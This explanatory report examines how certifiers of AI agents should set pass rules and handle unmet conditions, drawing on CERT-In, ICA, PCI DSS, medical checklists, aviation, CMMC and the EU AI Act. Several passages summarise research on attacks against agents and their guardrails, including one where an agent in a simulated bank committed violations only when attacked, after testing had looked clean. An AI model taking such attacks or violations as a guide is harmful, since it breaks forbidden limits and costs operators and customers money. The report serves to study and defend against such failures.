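Before judging a system, an assessor has to decide how much to demand of it, and CERT-In's guidelines use a mixed rule for this decision. They score the system from one to four on each of eight risk factors, including the seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, the scale of the impact and whether people can reverse it. The combined score places the system in one of four tiers, from low to critical.

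A combined score can hide one extreme risk. If the score were a simple average, a system with a four for reversibility and a one for everything else would score less than 1.4. The guidelines therefore have triggers that raise the tier whatever the score. According to Legal 500, one trigger applies to systems with privileged access to production environments, meaning the computers that run the live business. Another applies to systems that people cannot reliably stop, roll back or put into a safe state.

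Whether the second trigger applies to the refund agent depends on how many remedies must be missing. The retailer can stop the agent at once by switching off the payment server, but cannot roll back a payment. The trigger therefore applies, and moves the agent to a higher tier, if one missing remedy is enough, but not if all three must be missing.

Two further rules make it harder to argue for a lower tier. Missing information does not by itself justify a low score, so an operator gains nothing by leaving out awkward facts. Controls do not automatically lower the tier either. The retailer could not avoid an audit by citing its $5,000 limit, which is sensible because the audit is meant to test whether the limit works.

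The boundary between low and moderate risk matters most to a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. A company can review a low-risk system itself, and the review has to cover only two of the nine audit areas, governance and security. From the moderate tier upwards, an outside firm must audit all nine areas at least once a year. If the auditor and the company disagree about the tier, the higher rating prevails. But The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* points out that an outside auditor may never examine a system its owner rates low. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that the guidelines bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list, not the companies that build AI. The higher-rating rule therefore fails when a company rates its system low to avoid an outside audit.

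The guidelines also count serious problems differently from ICA. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that two or more critical problems, or an unsatisfactory opinion from the auditor, lead to a fresh audit within three months. Under ICA, one open critical finding is enough to block a certificate. Small firms must meet the full requirements for high-risk and critical systems. This fits the purpose of the tiers, because a wrong payment does the same damage whatever the size of the company that made it.

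### Levels instead of a single pass mark

A certifier can also award levels instead of a single pass or fail. Manheim and Homewood propose five levels for the supervision of AI systems, adapted from a Microsoft model. They reason that although a harm either happens or doesn't, the methods for preventing it can be better or worse.

| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not define the risks or show how its controls address them, and publishes nothing about them |
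| 2 | Publishes some safeguards, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves key ones unaddressed |
| 3 | Publishes a correct account of risks and safeguards, but does not monitor all the important risks |
| 4 | Matches safeguards to risks and publishes them, but only for some stages of the system's life or without continuous monitoring |
| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks |

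Each level combines several requirements, so strength on one does not earn the next level. If the retailer compares its log with the bank's list every morning but publishes nothing about its controls, it cannot reach Level 3, however good its checks are. This rule makes sense for outsiders, who have to rely on what a company publishes. A certifier can inspect private evidence, so it might prefer to grade the quality of the controls separately from the company's openness about them. Manheim and Homewood don't explain how to rate a team that monitors continuously, as Level 5 requires, but has an incomplete list of risks, which is typical of Level 2.

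A level also doesn't establish whether a system is acceptable. Manheim and Homewood want developers to argue separately that their supervision is sufficient for the risk, and they warn that no supervision will be enough for some systems. Their example of a system that arguably needs no supervision is an AI text-adventure game. A level that is more than enough for a game could be far too low for an agent that pays out money, so a certifier who uses levels still has to set a minimum for each use.

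Certification levels reduce the damage from measurement errors. With one pass mark at 80%, a system whose true score is exactly 80% has an even chance of refusal. If there is a lower level, a system that scores below 80% by bad luck loses one level instead of the whole certificate. However, adding levels adds boundaries, so more systems will be close to one.

Levels also change what companies apply for. Suppose a Level 4 certificate would bring the retailer $60,000 in new business, a Level 5 certificate would bring $100,000, and the retailer puts its chance of reaching Level 5 at 40%. If the certifier keeps refusals secret, the retailer should try for Level 5 first and fall back on Level 4. Ignoring fees, this is worth 0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $60,000, or $76,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for applying at Level 4 first. Other companies will reason the same way, so buyers will suspect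 that many Level 4 holders tried for Level 5 and failed, and will value Level 4 less.

If the certifier publishes refusals, buyers can tell these companies apart. Suppose a Level 4 certificate is worth only $30,000 to a company known to have failed at Level 5. Trying for Level 5 is now worth $58,000, so the retailer applies directly for Level 4. Buyers learn more about each applicant, but fewer companies attempt the harder assessment.

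ICA's arrangements are close to the secret version. Its public registry lists only certificates whose holders choose to appear, so it contains no refusals. The signed certificate includes the rating for each layer, but the registry omits these ratings. A buyer who checks only the registry cannot tell a system with 95% on every layer from one with four layers at the 70% minimum, and would have to ask the holder for the certificate.

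Levels work best for conditions that a system can usefully meet in part, such as how quickly the retailer notices a missing log entry. They are dangerous for conditions without which the possible harm has no limit. If a certifier gave its lowest level to an agent with no payment limit, customers might think the agent was of modest quality, when a single fault could empty the retailer's account.

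## Comparing the results of full and partial compliance in other fields

A certifier choosing a pass rule would want to know how much more often agents fail when they meet most of the conditions instead of all of them. No published study appears to compare outcomes for certified and uncertified AI agents. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so agents certified under it have had little time to build a record.

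Catalogues of failures cannot fill this gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 agent-related events disclosed since 2022. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects how the events were collected, so it does not measure the risk of using agents. Like other catalogues of failures, the registry leaves out agents that never failed.

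### Agents with some of their safeguards switched off

*MAS-Guard* (2026) reports laboratory tests of full and partial versions of a defence for groups of agents. How well a partial version worked depended on which components it kept. The full defence has three: local inspection of what each agent reads and does, fixed rules for the whole system, and checks of behaviour against the agents' tasks and roles. On one benchmark, every combination that included local inspection stopped all the attacks, so the other two components added nothing. On another, 15.0% of attacks succeeded against local inspection alone and 36.6% against the task-and-role checks alone.

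A full set of guardrails can make attacks more likely to succeed. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents as control-room operators. Switching on every guardrail cut the success rate of attacks by 11.1 to 16.7 percentage points for agents built on GPT-5.4 mini, but in one comparison it raised the rate by 9.8 points for agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is probably because the guardrails react to structured requests, and more of Claude Haiku 4.5's harmful output was ordinary prose.

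An assessor may also credit the wrong safeguard. In tests of five models, *ChannelGuard* (2026) found that some agents without any added defence stayed safe because the model provider filtered the attack or the model refused. If the refund agent passed its tests because of such a filter or refusal, the retailer could lose that protection when it changed provider.

In these experiments, researchers counted attacks they had chosen, but a certifier wants to know about harm over years of use. Medicine, payment security and workplace safety have much longer records.

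### All-or-none measurement

Suppose every patient in a hospital should receive five precautions, and staff deliver each precaution to 90% of patients. The hospital's average score is 90%. All-or-none measurement applies a conjunctive rule to each patient, counting the patient as a success only if they received all five precautions. If omissions are independent, the hospital scores 59% (0.9^5) on this measure. The score could be as low as 50% if no patient misses more than one precaution, or as high as 90% if the same 10% of patients miss all five.

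Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick argue for this measure in *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality* (2006), their reply to critics. They say that combining good measures makes flaws in a system far easier to see. They also want to place responsibility on the organisations that support doctors and nurses, because "trying harder is not the answer". A hospital that scores 90% may ask its staff to be a little more careful, while one that scores 59% has reason to reorganise the work.

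The argument is about how to find unreliable care and does not establish that four precautions out of five are useless. A patient who missed one minor precaution also counts the same under the measure as one who received none.

The two scores can move in opposite directions, as they did for PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) uses interim assessments, which take place several months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed a previous assessment.

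| Year | Controls missing, on average | Organisations with every control in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7% | 27.9% |
| 2023 | 4.5% | 14.3% |

The average organisation was missing fewer controls in 2023, but the share of organisations missing none had halved. Verizon suggests that the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to the low share. A certifier that published only one of these measures could truthfully report either progress or decline, depending on which it chose.

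### Whether one precaution is enough

Intensive care provides evidence on whether full compliance produces better results than partial compliance. A central line is a tube that carries drugs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. A standard bundle combines five precautions: washing hands, using full barriers such as gowns and drapes, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, choosing a suitable site for the line, and checking daily whether the patient still needs it.

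In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* (2011), Furuya, Dick and colleagues surveyed 250 hospitals and compared infection rates in 312 units. They analysed hand washing separately because it affects every kind of infection. They counted a unit as following a precaution only if it did so at least 95% of the time.

| Comparison | Difference in infections per 1,000 days of line use | 95% confidence interval |
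|---|---|---|
| At least one of three precautions, against none | −1.03 | −1.86 to −0.20 |
| The whole bundle, against none or part of it | −0.32 | −2.17 to 1.54 |

The first result corresponds to a 38% fall in infections, from 2.72 to 1.69 per 1,000 days. Units saw no measurable benefit from having a written policy, or from monitoring the bundle but following it less than 95% of the time. In this survey, a unit therefore seemed to benefit from following part of the bundle almost always, but not from following it only most of the time.

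The survey does not show that one precaution works as well as the whole bundle. Only 35 units reported following the whole bundle at least 95% of the time, so the second interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or none. The comparison group also contains units that followed one or two precautions, which would make the bundle's effect look smaller than it is.

The first result leaves out chlorhexidine, which weakened the association when it was included. Other studies have found that chlorhexidine works well, so Furuya and colleagues suggest that staff may not be letting it dry before they insert the line. A unit could then record that it used chlorhexidine without getting the benefit.

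By contrast, a smaller study, *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017), suggests that partial compliance can still reduce infections. It followed 444 lines in 390 patients at one intensive care unit. After the unit introduced one bundle for inserting lines and another for maintaining them, infections fell from 3.48 to 1.52 per 1,000 days, although compliance with the maintenance bundle was only 62.9%. However, compliance with the insertion bundle was 94.7%, and that bundle may account for most of the reduction. The study compared the unit's results with those from an earlier period, so other changes could also have contributed.

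Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's checklist to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied its introduction, and *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* summarises their results. Deaths after surgery fell significantly, even though teams completed the whole list for 4,353 of 11,151 patients (39%) and the median was 16 of the 22 items.

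That fall does not establish that an incomplete checklist works, since the completed ones could account for all of it. If they do, the surgical evidence supports the opposite conclusion from the central-line survey, where a single precaution was enough to make a difference. But lower mortality among patients with completed checklists would not prove that completing them saved lives, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die.

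The two fields may also differ because their precautions work in different ways. Each central-line precaution blocks bacteria in its own way, so one can help without the others. A surgical checklist works partly by making a team stop and talk, which the team may not have done if it filled in 16 boxes from memory.

### Better-run organisations comply more

Studies of whole hospitals or companies face a similar problem, because those that comply more fully tend to differ in other ways. In Verizon's data on PCI DSS, which has 12 key requirements, organisations that met some requirements were much more likely to meet the others. In 2023, the share of organisations that fully met each requirement ranged from 47.6% for security testing to 90.5% for encrypting card data in transit. If the requirements were independent, multiplying the 12 rates would give the share that met all of them, about 1%.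 The actual share was 14.3%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, which would mean that nine met every requirement, compared with fewer than one expected under independence.

An organisation that keeps meeting one requirement is more likely to keep meeting the others. It probably also hires better staff and replaces old equipment sooner. If it suffers fewer breaches, the standard may be only part of the reason.

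The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has the most impressive figures, but they rest on the weakest comparison. The scheme covers five areas of basic technical security, and companies can certify through a verified self-assessment or, for a higher level, independent testing. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre later gave a figure of 92%, which it got from the company that provides the scheme's free insurance. The UK government said this result proved that the scheme works.

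There is strong evidence that certified organisations claim less, but not that certification is the reason. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so the holders are an unusual group. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former holders, who thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. This suggests that they may have been more inclined towards security from the start, though they may also have been overconfident.

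Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If the certificate did nothing, a 92% difference would mean that other factors made uncertified policyholders 12.5 times as likely to claim, and an 80% difference would mean five times. Part of the gap could come from who takes the insurance. Eligible certified organisations get it free, while uncertified organisations that pay for the same cover may do so because they expect trouble.

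Claims are also an imperfect measure of harm. The free policy covers losses up to £25,000, so a company with a larger policy elsewhere might claim on that instead. When Pye Tait asked organisations that use the scheme to manage their suppliers whether they had noticed fewer incidents, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% found it too difficult to say.

Testing the controls themselves avoids the selection problem. Pye Tait cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. This is more direct evidence for the controls than the insurance data, but a count of vulnerabilities does not measure how many attacks would have happened.

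None of the Cyber Essentials figures separates full from partial compliance. An uncertified company may have four of the five controls or none, and the insurance comparison puts both in the same group.

### Separating the effect of a certificate from who applies

A study of workplace safety makes a better attempt to measure the effect of certification itself. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, required certain procedures but did not require a particular injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have exaggerated the benefit.

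To deal with this, they first matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked similarly likely to seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups start with 50 injuries a year, and injuries fall to 45 in the uncertified group and 36 in the certified one. Without certification, the certified group would presumably have had 45 injuries too, so the estimated effect is a reduction of nine, or 20%.

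They estimated a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases, and a 24% reduction in cases serious enough to change or restrict someone's job. Matching cannot remove differences that are missing from the data. For example, a company that appoints a determined safety manager may seek certification and cut injuries in the same year, and the estimate would then include the manager's effect as well as the certificate's.

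The benefit may also depend on the kind of work. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified US manufacturers and found larger safety gains where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. An agent that can turn a misread email into a payment within seconds is also tightly coupled, but a result from factories is only weak evidence that the same holds for software.

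Comparison groups help in medicine for the same reason. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 surgical checklist studies, found that only four had a comparison group observed at the same time. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18 studies that measured them and rose in one. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports one of the more convincing results, from Scotland. Surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% after hospitals introduced the checklist, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the fall.

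Furuya and colleagues included a similar check. Units that followed the central-line bundle did not have less pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which the bundle does not target. The researchers designed this check to catch hospitals that exaggerated their own performance, but it also weakens the idea that general good management explains the result, because better-run units should have had less pneumonia too.

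Random selection deals with the problem more directly. California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, so Toffel and other researchers could compare them with similar uninspected workplaces. Capital & Main reports that inspected workplaces in dangerous industries had 9.4% fewer injury claims over the next four years. This is less than half the reduction estimated for OHSAS 18001, but it is the effect of inspections rather than certification, so the difference does not show that the OHSAS estimate is too high.

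### Compliance judged after a breach

Ciske van Oosten of Verizon told eWeek in 2018 that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card-data breach had Requirement 10 (logging and monitoring) in place at the time. This seems to support treating observability as a necessary condition. In Verizon's 2023 interim assessments, 60.3% of organisations met the same requirement.

The two percentages would not be comparable even if they came from the same year. Investigators search a breached company's systems for whatever went wrong, whereas an ordinary assessor checks a sample. Many of the 60.3% might also have failed if they had been investigated as thoroughly. An attacker may also have switched off the logging, in which case the breach caused the compliance gap.

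The figure cannot show how often fully compliant companies suffer breaches either, because it leaves out companies that had no breach. Requirement 10 is also only one of the 12, so a company that met it may have failed others.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, says the standard protects payment data "when implemented and maintained properly". This may well be true, but no one can test it if people treat every breach as proof that the company had not maintained its controls properly. Assessors can avoid this problem by recording compliance before anyone knows the outcome, though the record becomes less reliable over time. According to Verizon's 2015 report, quoted by Digital Transactions, an assessment proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment", for the sites and systems that the assessor sampled.

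The refund agent's assessor should therefore date and store the score for each condition before the certificate takes effect. If the agent later pays a thief, an investigator can compare the payment with what the assessor believed at the time. Someone who first scored a 97% complete log after the theft would probably judge it more harshly.

### Attackers and changing models

Whether the central-line result applies to AI agents depends on the kind of threat. The result suggests that an operator could do one thing reliably and neglect the rest. But an attacker who knows the agent's weakest control will target it, unlike bacteria, which do not seek out the precaution a nurse has skipped.

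Attackers can also wait until the assessment is over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI agent in a simulated bank. In a preliminary trial, the researchers ran eight combinations of task and forbidden outcome with and without an attack. The agent committed six violations with the attack active and none without it, so an assessor who had seen only the runs without the attack would have had no warning.

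PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials deal with attackers, so their data are closer to the agent's situation than data from the medical studies. But Cyber Essentials is aimed at common attacks that need little skill, and its insurance figures may not apply to attacks designed for one particular agent. Unlike an accident at one factory, a trick that works on one agent may also work immediately on every other agent built on the same model.

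The other obstacle is how quickly AI agents change. Viswanathan and colleagues drew on 21 years of certification records, and one version of PCI DSS stayed in force for more than five years, but an AI agent's model may be replaced several times a year. Suppose that 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones cause a serious loss each year. A study would have to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. By the time the results arrived, many of the agents would be running on models that no assessor had examined.

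Certifiers could still borrow the better study designs. For example, a certifier with more applicants than inspectors could randomly choose which certified agents receive an extra inspection, as California's regulator did with workplaces, and compare their losses with those of the other certified agents.

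## Deciding what to do when a condition is unmet

Until certifiers have run such studies, an assessor who finds a gap has to decide what to do without knowing how much the gap adds to the risk. Existing and proposed schemes offer five responses. One of the refund agent's gaps is that only the retailer holds the log, and the table applies each response to that gap.

| Response | Result for the refund agent |
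|---|---|
| Refuse | It gets no certificate until an outsider can examine the log |
| Accept a substitute | The certifier relies on another record, such as the bank's list of payments |
| Grade the obligation in advance | The result depends on how strictly the scheme classed this condition before the retailer applied |
| Set a deadline | It gets a conditional certificate that lapses if the retailer misses the deadline |
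| Narrow the permission | It may pay only small refunds until better evidence exists |

### Refusal under ICA

An applicant cannot get an ICA certificate while a critical finding is open, and Schreck makes no exception for promised repairs. The assessor records a way to fix each critical finding, and the case returns to assessment until the applicant has closed them all. The software that runs the process blocks attempts to skip this step and logs who made them.

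This rule protects the certifier from bargaining. A retailer can't argue that its excellent log makes up for a missing payment limit, or that it will add the limit next month. But clients can press for a lenient rating instead, and an assessor who wants to please them can rate the missing limit as less than critical. A second person reviews the decision, but outsiders can't check the rating.

An applicant can also avoid refusal by leaving the faulty part out of the certificate's scope. ICA assessors look for seven patterns of failure, such as taking an action without warning the operator that it can't be undone. If a system is prone to one of these patterns, the applicant must either reduce the danger or exclude the affected part. The retailer could exclude payments and get a certificate for an agent that reads orders and sends emails. That certificate would be accurate but useless to an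 insurer worried about refunds, and it would be misleading if the retailer advertised it without mentioning the exclusion.

The lead assessor can recommend that ICA grant a certificate, grant it with conditions or defer it, so a system that fails stays in assessment and never receives a final refusal. The conditions can cover only lesser gaps, since no critical finding may remain open. Schreck gives no time limit for meeting the conditions. ICA may revoke the certificate if the holder later neglects its duties, but revocation is not automatic.

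### Equivalent safety in aviation

Aviation regulators have long accepted substitutes for unmet requirements. Under section 21.21 of the US federal aviation regulations, before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies most types of aircraft, it must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements or that any unmet provisions are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety".

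The section allows substitution only for airworthiness requirements, so an extra safety feature can't make up for breaking the rules on noise, emissions or fuel efficiency. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. An applicant could therefore offset every unmet airworthiness provision and still be refused because of a danger that no provision covers.

Under the federal statute, in OpenJurist's copy, the applicant must also certify that other factors make up for any unmet standards, and the head of the FAA has to agree. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order the agency still lists as active, sets out how officials document the negotiation and write a memorandum on the equivalent level of safety. A written record makes it harder for an applicant to win a concession in a meeting without later certifiers knowing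 why.

Equivalence is hard to judge when a substitute works differently from the safeguard it replaces. Suppose recalling refunds would recover half of all wrong payments, but the retailer can't recall them. Instead, it holds each refund for a day while an employee reviews it. The employee stops 60% of false claims but can't detect a fault in the order database that sends genuine refunds to strangers' cards.

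| Harm | Loss with neither safeguard | Loss with recall | Loss with the one-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of false claims | $40,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| One database fault | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The hold works better than recall against false claims but does not help with the database fault. An applicant could misleadingly call the hold "equivalent" by presenting only the first row, so a certifier should ask for equivalence against each harm the original condition addressed.

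The FAA can also add requirements, called special conditions, when a novel design feature makes the existing standards inadequate. These conditions establish a level of safety equivalent to that in the regulations. A certifier of AI agents needs the same power, because a list of requirements written for agents that pay refunds may omit some that matter for an agent that can also hire other agents.

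### Compensating controls in PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the card-data standard, has more detailed rules for substitutes. Under its Appendix B, a company may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must pass several tests:

- It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
- It gives a similar level of defence against the same risk.
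- It goes beyond what the standard already requires.
- It is in proportion to the extra risk that the gap creates.
- It works now and in the future, and does not excuse a task that the company missed in the past.

The third test stops a company from counting one safeguard twice. In the standard's example, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't offer complex passwords or lockouts after failed attempts as a substitute, because the standard already requires both. Neither would stop someone from intercepting a password.

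The company must explain each compensating control on a worksheet, and the assessor must re-examine the control every year. The most common abuse is making a temporary workaround permanent. A business constraint can be just a cost the company prefers not to pay, and the standard doesn't limit how many years a company can rely on a compensating control. Certifiers could ask at each renewal what the company has done to remove the constraint.

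Since version 4.0, released in 2022, PCI DSS has also offered a "customised approach", which lets a company meet the stated objective of many requirements with a control of its own design. The company doesn't have to show that a constraint prevents it from using the usual method, but it has to analyse the risk, and an assessor has to design tests for the new control. Companies that assess themselves can't use this approach, which makes sense because letting a company choose its own safeguard is risky when it also judges whether the safeguard works.

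### Grading obligations in advance under UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, sets out in advance how to handle unmet conditions. The developer writes an assurance case, and the standard lists the points the case should address. Each point belongs to one of four main classes, which differ in how far the developer may deviate. The last column shows how a scheme for refund agents might use these classes.

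| Class | Deviation allowed | Possible condition for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | None | A payment limit that the agent can't change |
| Required | Only if the point is incompatible with the product, with a recorded reason | Notice of changes to the model |
| Highly recommended | With a recorded reason | The ability to recall a refund |
| Recommended | Freely | A public summary of incidents |

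The difference between the two middle classes matters most. A developer whose agent follows fixed rules and has no AI model could deviate from the condition requiring notice of model changes, but a developer who merely finds the notices expensive could not. Cost might justify doing without recall if the developer also showed that the remaining losses were acceptable.

Grading conditions by importance makes results more predictable and settles how much each one matters before anyone has a commercial interest in a particular applicant. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, so the developer can't approve its own reasons for deviating. But a developer can define its product narrowly to make a difficult condition seem irrelevant, or give the same vague reason for every deviation. An assessor can test a reason by asking what harm the condition was meant to prevent and what prevents it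 now.

Companies that help write a standard can also argue that an expensive condition belongs in a weaker class. If they succeed, the damage is greater than from one bad decision, because the change affects every later certificate. A fixed class also doesn't adjust for other controls, such as a payment limit that makes recall less important. A scheme can deal with this by making recall mandatory above a stated loss and highly recommended below it.

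### CMMC's 180-day deadline

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US defence department's scheme for contractors that handle its sensitive information. Level 2 has 110 requirements. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. Under section 170.21 of the programme's regulations, a company can receive conditional status only if:

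- it scores at least 80%, or 88 points;
- every deferred requirement is worth one point, except that a company may defer a three-point gap if it encrypts data but its encryption lacks official validation;
- it has not deferred any of six named requirements, which cover connections to outside systems, information posted in public, the system security plan, escorting visitors, records of physical access, and control of keys and similar devices.

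A high score is therefore not enough.

| Unmet requirements | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 worth one point each, none on the prohibited list | 88 | Yes |
| 23 worth one point each | 87 | No |
| One worth five points | 105 | No |

The company then has 180 days to fix the gaps and pass a reassessment of them. If it fails, its conditional status expires, and it can't win new contracts that require Level 2 until it regains that status. The government may also use its remedies under any existing contract. If the company passes, it receives final status with the same start date as its conditional status, so taking longer to fix the gaps doesn't extend the certificate. Level 1, which has only basic requirements, doesn't let companies defer any of them.

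These rules are stronger than an ordinary promise to improve because the status expires without anyone having to revoke it. But a company can still plan to reach exactly 88 points and treat the last 22 requirements as optional for six months. It can also try to get a gap counted as met by calling it a "temporary deficiency". CMMC assessors treat such a deficiency, for example a fault that appears after a control is in place, as met if the company has a suitable plan to correct it. That is reasonable for a server awaiting a software update, but the regulations exclude controls the company never finished installing, so assessors should ask for evidence that the control once worked.

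A certifier can't copy another scheme's list, because the point values reflect that scheme's risks. Creating and keeping system logs is worth five points, so no company can defer it, but protecting those logs from unauthorised changes is worth only one. For a defence contractor, the main concern is an intruder, whom both the contractor and the certifier want to catch. In the refund agent's case, the retailer itself might want to alter the log, so protecting it from changes deserves much more weight.

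Setting a deadline also leaves the danger in place until the deadline passes. Over 180 days, a fault in the refund agent could cost up to $900,000 under the $5,000 daily limit, or $260,000 if the retailer added a limit of $10,000 in any seven days. A certifier should calculate the largest possible loss before the deadline and agree to wait only if the people who would bear that loss could afford it.

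### Certifying a narrower use

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also certifies aircraft for restricted purposes such as spraying crops, towing gliders and fighting forest fires. It can drop requirements that it finds inappropriate for the purpose, but the applicant still has to show that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe "when it is operated under the limitations prescribed for its intended use". The safety argument therefore depends on the restriction, and it no longer supports the certificate if an operator ignores that restriction.

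Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, apply a similar idea to systems that learn. They propose that a certificate should list permitted combinations of use and context, which certifiers revise as they learn more. In the first of three stages, developers test models and software in controlled settings. They then put the system into difficult real situations under close oversight to find out where it fails. Finally, they deploy it for the permitted uses and reduce monitoring as evidence accumulates. They can return to an earlier stage at any time.

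Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and so could land on a delivery robot. Concrete buildings block the signal more often in a city than in a suburb, so the drone is more likely to cause an accident in the city. A certifier could permit suburban deliveries first. The certifier could also permit city flights if the drone is redesigned to land only in marked rooftop zones, which would keep it away from the robot. Bakirtzis and colleagues want certification to influence the design so that such changes are possible, since a certifier who arrives after the drone is finished can only restrict where it flies.

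They compare the process with the staged approval of new drugs, but admit that drug procedures don't transfer directly to software. As in drug trials, learning during deployment exposes some people to the risk before the evidence is complete. But people in a drug trial usually agree to take part, while a pedestrian under a drone or a customer emailing a refund agent may not know that a trial is under way.

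### Authority that shrinks with the evidence

The next step is to let software change the permission while the system runs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a method that derives an agent's current permission from its current evidence. With the notation simplified, the derivation is

E* = the items of evidence in E that are valid and apply to the current situation X

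C = the claims that E* supports

A = F(M, X, E*, C, P), where A never exceeds M

Here M is the most that the agent's owner will ever allow, P is the policy that turns claims into permissions, and A is what the agent may do now. For the refund agent, the steps could work as follows:

1. The retailer sets M at $200 for each refund.
2. The software discards evidence that has expired or that someone has tampered with. It also sets aside evidence that doesn't fit the current situation. A test on English emails remains valid when customers start to write in Spanish, but it doesn't apply to their emails.
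3. The software checks what the remaining evidence supports. The claim "the agent understands refund requests" now has no support for Spanish.
4. The policy responds by lowering the limit for Spanish requests to $20 and requiring a person's approval.
5. The permission gets a new version number, and the payment server rejects any refund approved under the old one.

The distinction between valid and applicable evidence is the most useful part. It is enough to show that the old test no longer covers what the agent is doing, without also showing that the agent has become worse.

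Shajari tested the method on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the policy at first allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders, not place live ones. It restored the old permission when the market returned to conditions that the evidence covered. In another test, the software rejected an order that had been approved before a cut but hadn't yet reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which was unrelated to the evidence, didn't affect the permission.

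These tests show that the software follows its rules in a few prepared cases. They involved no real money and didn't measure whether the method prevents losses. They covered only how an agent loses and regains permission, not how it earns more than it started with, which Shajari's design would also allow, up to the owner's ceiling. The software responds only to changes that someone has told it to watch for, and it can't stop a payment that an outside company has already accepted.

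The policy is the easiest part to abuse. In Shajari's tests, a second, more lenient policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000 after the same change in evidence. A retailer that writes its own policy could decide that missing evidence makes almost no difference. Shajari's design prevents the agent from judging its own evidence or raising its own ceiling, but a certifier should also approve the policy and set the smallest acceptable cut to that ceiling in advance.

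Narrowing a permission can also fail to reduce the possible loss. Lowering the refund agent's limit from $200 to $50 per refund doesn't reduce the most the retailer can lose in a day unless the retailer also lowers the limit on total daily refunds.

### Partial use of EU standards and codes

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows only part of a harmonised standard can still meet the law in full. Harmonised standards are voluntary technical standards that the EU has recognised. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows only part of the standard has to show in another way that its system meets the remaining requirements.

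For biometric systems, applying the relevant standards only in part also changes who carries out the assessment. Under Article 43, a provider that has fully applied the standards may assess the system itself or use a notified body. A provider that has applied them only in part, or not at all, must use a notified body. It is sensible to require more outside checking when there is weaker evidence that a system meets the standards. But for the other high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system even if it has followed no standard. A provider could then claim to be "aligned" with a standard without stating which parts it left out.

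Under Article 46, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the act's requirements, so the exception postpones the full procedure without removing the conditions.

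In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system before they ask for this permission. If permission is then refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results. This rule weakens the incentive to invent an emergency, but it can't reverse an arrest that officers have already made.

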